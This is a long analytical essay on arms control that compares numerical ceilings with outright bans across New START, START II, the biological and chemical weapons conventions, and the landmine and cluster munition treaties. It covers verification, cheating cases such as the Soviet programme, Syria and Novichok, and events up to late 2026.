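In September 2016, the United States declared 1,367 deployed warheads under New START. Its ten deployed B-2 bombers and 46 deployed B-52s counted as one warhead each, so the other 1,311 warheads were on missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that up to 800 nuclear weapons are available for the American bombers. The estimate is from 2026, but if it was also about right in 2016, loading the bombers would have given the United States up to 2,111 deployed weapons while it still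 declared 1,367. The treaty would have allowed this, even though 2,111 is about 560 over its limit of 1,550.

New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* disputed the claim that the treaty cut warheads by a third, citing the rule that counts each bomber as one warhead. A country could have 2,200 warheads under the American reading of the Moscow Treaty, with 1,400 on missiles and 800 at the bases of 60 bombers. New START would count the same force as 1,460 warheads, so the country would comply without moving any weapons.

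The criticism's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the limit of 700 missiles and bombers. Each bomber counts towards that limit, so a country can exploit the rule only by giving up missiles, and large bombers are very expensive. Treating bombers leniently may also push governments towards the least dangerous way of holding the same number of weapons. Bombers take hours to reach a target and their commanders can call them back, so they are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

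### Keeping track of permitted missiles

START I's monitoring rules were most elaborate for mobile ICBMs, which the United States had first wanted to ban. American officials doubted they could find the missiles on Soviet roads and railways, let alone count them. The Soviet Union refused a ban, so the two sides settled on the sublimit of 1,100 warheads and then had to make it verifiable.

Verification followed each missile through its life. Inspectors at the assembly plant's gate counted missiles as they came out. The owner recorded each one's serial number, which the treaties call a unique identifier, in a shared database and reported when the missile moved between sites or left its base for an exercise. An owner could keep no more than 250 spare missiles, which limited how many it could suddenly add to its force. To retire a missile, the owner had to destroy it in an agreed way.

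New START's negotiators thought they could manage with less monitoring. The Soviet Union had built dozens of new missiles a year in the 1980s, but by 2010 Russia was adding fewer than ten. One American inspector at the Votkinsk plant, where monitoring had begun under the INF Treaty, called the job "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect. The new treaty ended monitoring at the plant's gate and instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left.

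New START extended the serial numbers to every ICBM, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber it covered, and also restricted where they could be. Under Article IV, deployed ICBM launchers were allowed only at ICBM bases. Spare missiles were allowed only at certain kinds of site, such as storage, repair and test facilities, or in transit for up to 30 days. These rules banned them from all other places, even though the treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles. A missile at a permitted site was still a violation if it was listed somewhere else in the treaty's database.

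The two sides exchanged full data every six months and notified each other of changes in between. By late April 2020 they had sent 19,852 notifications, or nearly six a day since the treaty took effect.

Inspectors checked whether the declarations were true. A State Department fact sheet (Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010) lists an annual quota of ten "Type One" visits, to bases with deployed weapons, and eight "Type Two" visits, to sites with only non-deployed ones. The total of 18 was lower than START I's 28, but a Type One visit combined two of the older inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that inspectors had to cover only 35 Russian sites, compared with 70 sites in four former Soviet republics under START I.

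On a Type One visit, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at the base before the inspectors chose a missile. The hosts then opened it and could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Inspectors never checked the whole total this way, so catching cheating depended on chance. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts one extra warhead on 40 of them. If inspectors check ten missiles a year, each picked at random, their chance of finding at least one overloaded missile that year is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the country overloads only four missiles, the chance is about 10% in a year and 60% over nine years. The inspections were likely to catch cheating on a scale that might matter, but could easily miss a handful of extra warheads, too few to matter in a force of 1,550.

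### What New START removed

New START gave the United States and Russia until February 2018 to reduce their forces. According to the totals they declared, the United States made nearly all the reductions.

| | US, February 2011 | US, September 2017 | Russia, February 2011 | Russia, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,800 | 1,393 | 1,537 | 1,444 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 882 | 660 | 521 | 527 |
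| All launchers and bombers | 1,124 | 800 | 865 | 779 |

Russia was already under the warhead limit when New START took effect. Its count rose to 1,796 in September 2016, which was legal because the deadline had not arrived, but had fallen by more than 350 when the deadline came 17 months later. Russia was retiring old missiles in any case, but the timing suggests that the limit made it retire them sooner. This is evidence against the view of some American critics, who concluded from Russia's low starting count that the United States had made concessions for nothing.

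Many of the American cuts were easy to reverse. The INF Treaty had required crews to saw missiles apart, but New START let a country remove a silo from the count by filling it with gravel, or a launch tube by removing its hatch. The US Navy disabled four of the 24 tubes on each ballistic missile submarine and went on using the rest. The treaty allowed the other side to see a demonstration of each method but not to reject it, and Russia complained in 2018 that it could not confirm that these changes were permanent. Its concern proved reasonable when Congress provided $62 million in July 2025 to reopen the tubes, with work to begin after New START expired.

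### A ban inside a ceiling

START II, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, came closest to combining the two forms of limit. It set an interim ceiling of 3,800 to 4,250 warheads, with no more than 1,200 on multiple-warhead ICBMs and 650 on heavy ICBMs. In a second phase, the overall ceiling would drop to between 3,000 and 3,500 and both sublimits would drop to zero, so each party could keep thousands of strategic warheads but no more than one on any land-based missile.

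START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads was based on the theory of crisis stability. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each enemy silo to be reasonably sure of destroying it. If every missile on both sides carries one warhead, the attacker must use 200 missiles to destroy 100, which leaves it worse off. If every missile carries ten, the attacker can use 20 missiles, carrying 200 warheads, to destroy 100 missiles carrying 1,000. Striking first then looks advantageous. Submarines at sea are very hard to find and attack, so the treaty let their missiles keep several warheads each.

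START II's ban on multiple-warhead ICBMs would have been harder to monitor than the INF Treaty's ban on testing and production. It would have let Russia keep up to 105 of its six-warhead SS-19s if it removed five warheads from each. A photograph would not show whether Russia had removed the warheads, so inspectors would still have had to look under the nose cone.

The treaty would also have required bigger changes to Russia's existing force. In the 1990 data, ICBMs carried 64% of the Soviet Union's strategic warheads and 23% of America's. The United States would have had to cut its submarine warheads heavily, but it could have kept submarine missiles, its preferred weapon. Russia would have had to scrap the multiple-warhead ICBMs it preferred and, to stay near the ceiling, buy hundreds of new single-warhead missiles when it could barely afford to build any.

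The US Senate approved START II in January 1996. The Russian parliament put off its vote for years, and in 1997 the two governments moved the treaty's final deadline from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. Parliament approved the treaty in April 2000, but on the condition that it would take effect only if the United States accepted several agreements on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. The Senate never voted on those agreements. In June 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the next day Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II.

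Russia has since deployed new multiple-warhead ICBMs, including the RS-24 Yars. The United States had reduced every Minuteman III to one warhead by 2015, although no treaty required it. That choice is reversible. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that about half of the 400 deployed Minuteman missiles could carry three warheads each, which would bring the force to 800 warheads. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in October that the Trump administration would be right to add warheads.

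### What a ceiling offers that zero does not

Governments accepted limits on strategic weapons because the limits let them keep a deterrent. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, enough for either to devastate the other after absorbing an attack, so neither had to trust the other completely. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage.

Ceilings also let the parties arm themselves differently. Article II of New START gives each party the right to decide "the composition and structure of its strategic offensive arms". The United States relies heavily on submarines, while Russia can hide mobile missiles across its large territory. By 2010 American officials agreed that Russia's mobile ICBMs could help stability, because they were likely to survive a first strike. Twenty-five years earlier the United States had wanted to ban them. If it had succeeded,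 the ban would have outlasted the reasoning behind it, as Schelling feared narrow prohibitions would.

A cap like New START's leaves room for small errors, which the INF Treaty's ban did not. Between March and September 2020 the American total rose by 84 warheads and 20 launchers, probably because one submarine came back from maintenance. The new total of 1,457 warheads was still under the limit, so the rise was no cause for alarm. Even going over the limit need not end a treaty. The State Department judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024, but it found no large-scale activity above the limits, and the United States did not withdraw.

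A country can tell that an excess is small only if it can estimate the other side's forces. By 2024 the United States relied on satellites and other national technical means for its estimate of Russian forces, because the rest of New START's verification system had stopped working.

### New START's last years and what followed

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In early 2021 Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty by five years, the most its text allowed, two days before it would have lapsed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would still respect the central limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Putin required the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks before Russia would return. The U.S. State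 Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) records that the United States withheld its data from March 2023 and its notifications from June.

For nearly three years, the limits remained in place without the means of verifying them. They held up better than one might expect because both countries had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers around them. Exceeding the limits by much would have taken money and time as well as a decision to do so.

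In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty ended, without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead.

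American objections were largely about weapons the old ceiling did not count. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that New START had left out tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. He also wanted limits on Russia's new kinds of strategic weapon and on China's growing arsenal. China replied that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger forces first.

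No treaty has replaced New START. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the central limits for as long as the United States did. This unilateral promise has no inspections, data exchange or end date. In August the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) said the Trump administration had talked about negotiations but taken no meaningful steps towards sustained ones. The next month the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

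The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months and load its bombers within days or weeks. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. The federation thinks this very unlikely, partly because a submarine with fully loaded missiles gives its commanders fewer options for a limited strike.

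The declaration that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping issued in Shenzhen on 19 November promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That morning, Trump had told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. Xi repeated China's view that the world should eventually prohibit and destroy all nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that he did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates.

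## Biological and chemical weapons: bans on materials that have lawful uses

Hospitals, vaccine makers and pesticide factories need many of the microbes, chemicals and machines that a weapons programme would use, whereas an SS-20 missile has no civilian use. The treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons therefore have to distinguish weapons from lawful materials that may be identical to them. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two gives some idea of how far inspection can solve this problem.

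### A ban that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, the treaty supplemented the Geneva Protocol's ban on using such weapons and has 189 parties.

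Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, make, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of a kind or in an amount that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work, such as vaccination, prevents disease.) To apply this test, an official has to ask which organism a laboratory holds, how much of it, and why. A gram of anthrax in a vaccine laboratory passes, but a tonne of dried spores milled fine enough to lodge in the lungs does not. The treaty gives no figures for the cases in between. It also has no list of banned organisms. A list would have missed agents that scientists had yet to discover or engineer, which the purpose test covers automatically.

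The same article bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use these agents for hostile purposes. A bomb built to scatter spores has no peaceful use, so finding one proves a violation almost as conclusively as finding an SS-20 did. But a government can leave its bombs unfilled until shortly before it plans to use them.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments doubted that inspections could work, and they were willing to accept a ban without inspections because they thought biological weapons had little military value. President Nixon had already renounced the weapons for the United States in 1969.

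### The Soviet programme under the ban

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who has joined. In 1975 it announced that it had no biological weapons to destroy. By then its leaders had approved a large expansion of their programme, partly because the prominent molecular biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had persuaded them that genetic engineering could produce better weapons.

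Much of the expansion took place inside Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, and did make some. It also ran an institute for dangerous bacteria at Obolensk, near Moscow, and one for viruses, including smallpox, at Koltsovo in Siberia. Its anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan had ten fermenters of 20,000 litres each. Ken Alibek, who ran the plant and later became Biopreparat's deputy head, said that in wartime the plant could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year. The Ministry of Defence had its own, older laboratories. The highest estimates put the programme's total workforce at about 60,000 at its peak in the late 1980s.

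Most of these people knew only a cover story. Outsiders and junior staff were told that the institutes did ordinary civilian biotechnology. Employees who had seen too much to believe that were told that the work was meant to defend the country against an enemy's germs. Article I allows both kinds of work, so a visitor to the laboratories would not necessarily have seen anything that contradicted either story.

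The first strong public sign of the programme came from an accident on 2 April 1979, when a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air and at least 66 people died. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found this plausible, because livestock in the region do catch anthrax. The argument went on until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson then found that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the release. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed less than a gram.

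Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, revealed much more when he defected to Britain in October 1989. The British and American governments confronted Moscow privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The experts saw fermenters and aerosol test chambers on a scale they did not think vaccine work could explain. Their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Alibek defected in 1992, and that year Russia admitted that an offensive programme had continued until March. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign visitors, and in recent years the US government has assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme.

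The Biological Weapons Convention survived extensive Soviet cheating. The United States left the INF Treaty over a far smaller breach, partly because some American officials wanted intermediate-range missiles. But the United States had given up biological weapons before the convention existed, and the Soviet programme did not make it want them back. A ban may survive a great deal of cheating if the parties that comply have little use for the weapon.

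### What a vial or a fermenter proves

The biological ban sets the number of weapons at zero, but for an inspector in a laboratory it works much more like a ceiling. Once the Soviet Union had destroyed its last SS-20, any further one would have been a violation. A frozen anthrax culture at Obolensk was not a violation in itself, because vaccine researchers also need such cultures. Suppose that every weapons laboratory has one, and so do 90% of the lawful laboratories that study the disease. An inspector who starts with a 20% suspicion and finds a culture should raise it only to about 22%. An analyst who saw an SS-20 under the proposed ceiling of 100 warheads would have learned just as little about whether the Soviet Union had exceeded it.

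Equipment is hardly better evidence. Under a 1992 agreement, British, American and Russian experts visited one another's non-military sites. The Russians chose a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax and that Pfizer had since used to make antibiotics. They later claimed that it could still produce weapons. They had a motive to say so, but a plant that can grow one microbe in bulk can often grow others.

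The quantity of a material is more revealing than its presence, if inspectors can compare it with what the stated purpose would need. UN inspectors did this in Iraq in 1995, using powers the Security Council had given them after the Gulf War. The Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody such powers. The inspectors added up Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Iraq had bought nearly 40 tonnes, supposedly for hospital tests, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. This was about 200 years' supply of a product that spoils within a few years. Iraq admitted that July that it had made biological agents, but admitted putting them into weapons only after a senior official defected in August.

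### Numerical limits inside the chemical ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It too defines a weapon by purpose. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making such a chemical) is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement.

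This makes some substances legal for one use and illegal for another. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. In March 2026, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* reported that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine had in several instances contained CS, a common tear gas. Chemists could identify the gas, but investigators still had to establish where it came from and what it was for.

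Unlike the biological treaty, the chemical one lists substances in schedules and sets numerical thresholds for them. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no other use, according to the UK government's guidance for companies (2016). Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives the thresholds at which Schedule 2 plants become open to inspection.

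| Group | Example | Number | Effect of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 1 tonne per country | No country may hold more |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | Above it, inspectors may visit the plant |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once as a war gas | 200 tonnes a year | Above it, inspectors may visit the plant |
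| Other organic chemicals | Many pesticides | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for a chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Above it, the country must declare the plant |

Only the limit on Schedule 1 chemicals is a ceiling. Governments use the other numbers to determine what to report, and inspectors use them to decide where to look. A company may make 5,000 tonnes of phosgene a year if it does so openly and for a lawful purpose. The threshold is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because these elements are found in chemical weapons such as sarin (phosphorus and fluorine) and mustard gas (sulphur).

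FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the Schedule 1 rules, which are much more detailed. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total and may acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. It must make most of them at a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work, such as testing gas masks, and approved research or medical sites may make up to 10 kg a year each. A research or medical laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year does not have to declare this production. At the single small facility, inspectors mainly check that the total does not exceed 1 tonne.

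The chemical ban includes a numerical ceiling, which makes some violations easier to judge. A government with 2 tonnes of sarin has broken the rule even if it sincerely wants the sarin for testing gas masks. The ban also prohibits large-scale production outside one declared facility, whatever the national total. The biological ban has no numerical ceiling, so a government with 100 kg of anthrax can keep arguing about how much its vaccine research needs.

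A tonne of sarin would fill about 16 of the larger rockets fired at Ghouta, near Damascus, in 2013, which UN investigators estimated could each hold about 56 litres. The treaty therefore applies the purpose test below the one-tonne ceiling as well as above it. Under the treaty, a factory that makes a banned agent as an unavoidable by-product does not count as a weapons plant if the agent is no more than 3% of its output and the factory is open to inspection.

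Routine inspections mostly check what a government has declared. To cover undeclared sites, the convention lets any party demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another party's territory, and that party cannot refuse. The host may still restrict what inspectors see in order to protect secrets. These powers go beyond what the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in the INF Treaty, but no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years.

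### What the parties destroyed

Eight countries declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of agent. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in September 2017. The United States had nearly 28,000 tonnes and destroyed the last of them on 7 July 2023, at an army depot in Kentucky. This completed the destruction of all the stockpiles that members had declared up to then. The treaty had set a deadline of 2007, with a possible extension to 2012, so destruction finished 11 years after the latest date allowed. The work was slow because crews had to burn or neutralise the agent safely, often after draining it from old and leaking munitions.

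OPCW inspectors verified the destruction and saw more of the weapon destroyed than inspectors did under the INF Treaty, which had let each owner remove and keep the nuclear device before crews cut up the missile. The ban does not deserve all the credit, because the US Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of its ageing chemical stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. But the convention extended the commitment to Russia and gave both countries a way to check it.

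No comparable figure exists for biological weapons. The convention gave parties nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful purposes, but it assigned no one to check that they did.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in September 2013 as the United States threatened air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy, but it kept other weapons undeclared. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the OPCW had been unable since 2014 to confirm that the declaration was complete. Syrian forces attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and Douma with chlorine in 2018.

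Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, because water companies and factories use too much of it. It becomes a chemical weapon when used to poison people. The Assad government may have turned to chlorine because it had lost most of its sarin and could still lawfully own chlorine. This is close to displacement, although the attacks were illegal. In January 2026, OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

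OPCW inspectors knew that Syria's declaration was unreliable long before they could find what was missing from it. By March 2026 they had resolved only seven of the 26 problems they had identified, and they thought that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. Syria had declared 26 locations when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Associated Press (2026) reported. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government helped OPCW teams visit sites and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents.

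Evidence disappeared even though the Syrian government was cooperating. In August 2025, chemists from the old programme told the OPCW that there were 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW could not visit until the area was safe, so it asked the Syrians to guard the cylinders in the meantime. The cylinders were gone when its team arrived in January 2026. Syrian officials said that somebody had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that might have come from gas cylinders.

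In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva (2026)). The old rule about sightings did apply here, because a bomb built to spread a toxic chemical is clearly a chemical weapon, whereas the OPCW had said only that the missing cylinders could count as chemical weapons.

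In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort in Syria since 2014. In July, OPCW members had restored the voting rights they took from Syria in 2021, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he still did not expect a completely accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes had hit some of the sites.

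### Novichok and the limits of a list

In March 2018 somebody smeared a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed late in the Cold War, on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury, England. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess died that July after her partner found the perfume bottle that had held the poison. Less than six months before the attack, the OPCW had confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attack, and Russia denied involvement.

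The Novichoks were not on any schedule at the time. The purpose test still made it illegal to poison people with them, but Russia had no duty to report them as Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2019 the members added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect (OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022)). The change came into force in June 2020. Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that OPCW laboratories found to be similar to the newly listed chemicals but not among them.

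Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog. Chemists had studied it as a possible painkiller in the 1990s but abandoned it because it was too toxic. The head of the OPCW said that any chemical counts as a weapon if it is used to poison someone, whatever its source, and that the Biological Weapons Convention could also apply.

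Inspectors could hardly have prevented these poisonings. A murder takes far less than 100 grams, and a laboratory that made so little might never appear in a declaration. The OPCW helped mainly afterwards, when laboratories outside the accusing country identified the Novichoks. That made Britain's accusation harder to dismiss as propaganda, but it did not bring a suspect to court.

The OPCW's power to assign blame is also narrow. In 2018 its members told it to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but not elsewhere. In March 2026 its head called reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war a serious concern, but said his staff had no authority to investigate unless a government made a well-supported request. No government had made one.

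### What inspection added

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) draws on many past treaties to argue that a treaty may need formal verification if states can develop the weapon in secret. The chemical and biological cases partly support this. Chemical inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of agent. They also kept a record of Syria's omissions for a decade, which left its new government with a list of questions to answer. The biological convention had no inspectors to keep such a record. Western governments raised the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak in 1980, and in 1988 they were still arguing over the Soviet claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

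Neither system was good at finding a programme that a government was still determined to hide. Defectors exposed most of the Soviet programme, and a change of government opened the Syrian one. Chemical inspectors have an advantage over someone looking at an ordinary fermenter because they can test samples for traces of nerve agent, but they have to get into the right building first.

### Whether a ceiling would have been easier to check

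The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed on a ceiling for chemical weapons. In June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing them and to cut each side's stocks to 5,000 tonnes by the end of 2002. Bush had also wanted a worldwide treaty to let the United States keep 2% of its stockpile until every country able to make chemical weapons had joined. He gave up that demand in May 1991, and the 1990 agreement never took effect.

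That ceiling would have been easier to check than the INF ceiling of 100 warheads because it came with a ban on production, so a working production line would have been a violation even while both sides still had weapons. Such a ban was practical because shells full of mustard gas can sit in a bunker for decades, whereas missiles need replacement parts and test flights. Inspectors would still have had to measure and guard the stocks for as long as the parties kept them, and to determine whether a chemical shell found in an army depot was one of the permitted ones. A total ban removed the need to make that distinction, but inspectors would have had to worry about pesticide plants and chlorine tanks under either rule.

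A cap on biological agents would have made even less sense, because they reproduce. A milligram of bacteria needs about 30 doublings to become a tonne, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion, and at one doubling an hour that would take 30 hours. A real plant would need longer, because workers have to move the culture through larger and larger vessels and then dry it. But a state that kept only its permitted kilogram could build a large arsenal about as easily as one that kept a hundred kilograms.

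In the 1990s, negotiators drafting a verification protocol for the biological convention argued over whether to set quantity limits. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities. Western governments objected that thresholds would make smaller amounts seem acceptable and weaken the purpose test. The chemical treaty shows that quantity limits and a purpose test can work together, so that objection may not have been decisive. A better reason to refuse was that bacteria multiply so fast that a stock below the threshold could soon exceed it. Limits on fermenter capacity would have been more useful than limits on stocks, but they would have mainly restricted makers of vaccines, antibiotics and enzymes.

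### The talks on biological verification

The protocol talks collapsed in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the proposed inspections would not catch a determined cheater but would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The same worry about foreign inspectors had shaped the American position on the INF Treaty in 1987.

Governments did not seriously return to the subject until December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. One of its seven topics is compliance and verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made measurable progress in August 2026, particularly on a mechanism to review developments in science and technology. They remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials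 and know-how, which some states see as obstacles to peaceful research. They had five negotiating days left to finish their report to a review conference in 2027.

The group met again in Geneva on 7 December. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He also warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology are making it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons.

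## Landmines and cluster munitions: bans that rely on stigma

Two later treaties also ban a class of weapons without assigning anyone to inspect. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, often called the Ottawa Treaty, covers antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 covers bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode at first and then lie in fields like mines. Both treaties depend on stigma. Their supporters hope that condemnation at home and abroad will make a government stop using these weapons. If a ban creates a clearer norm than a limit does, the advantage should be visible with these two treaties.

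Governments tried limits on mines first. In the mid-1990s, negotiators under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to only modest new restrictions, because every state had to consent and the heaviest users of mines would not accept more. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments in October 1996 to bypass that process and return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 governments signed it.

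### A short promise and a long definition

Each party to the antipersonnel mine treaty promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or transfer these mines, or to help anyone else do so, according to the text published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service. The cluster munitions convention repeats the promise almost word for word.

The mine treaty's exceptions come from its definition, which Justice Canada reproduces in the country's implementing law. The definition covers mines that explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". The treaty therefore allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. It also allows anti-vehicle mines, even those with an anti-handling device, which detonates the mine when somebody tries to move it.

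The cluster convention's definition is more technical. The United Nations text excludes munitions that release flares or smoke, and those designed only for air defence. It also excludes weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if they meet the conditions listed in the Justice Canada version. Each submunition must weigh more than 4 kg, be able to find and attack a single target, and have electronic mechanisms to destroy or deactivate itself. One could ask why nine submunitions should be acceptable and ten not, as Schelling asked of nuclear weapons, but few people outside defence ministries have heard of this exception.

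Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters deliberately put the compromises that governments needed in the fine print, because a total prohibition helps to stigmatise a weapon. If so, the norm that the public can remember, "no landmines", is clearer than the legal rule, which still allows armies to buy some types of mine.

The exceptions left some room for switching to permitted weapons, though these were not always equal substitutes. Much of the appeal of an ordinary mine is that it works unattended, while a remote-controlled mine needs a soldier to stay and watch.

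### What members gave up and who stayed outside

Members of the landmine and cluster munition treaties have destroyed far more weapons than the INF Treaty's parties did, though these weapons were much cheaper and less powerful. Most of the figures on mines below come from Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), and most of those on cluster munitions come from Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026).

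| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| Parties in late 2026 | 162 | 112 |
| Stocks destroyed | More than 55 million mines, by 94 states | 1.49 million munitions with 179 million submunitions, by 42 states |
| Parties with stocks still to destroy | Greece and Ukraine | None declared |
| Parties keeping some for training or research | 62 | 6 |
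| Non-parties that make the weapon or have not ruled it out | 12 | 18 |
| Non-parties that recently used it | Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |

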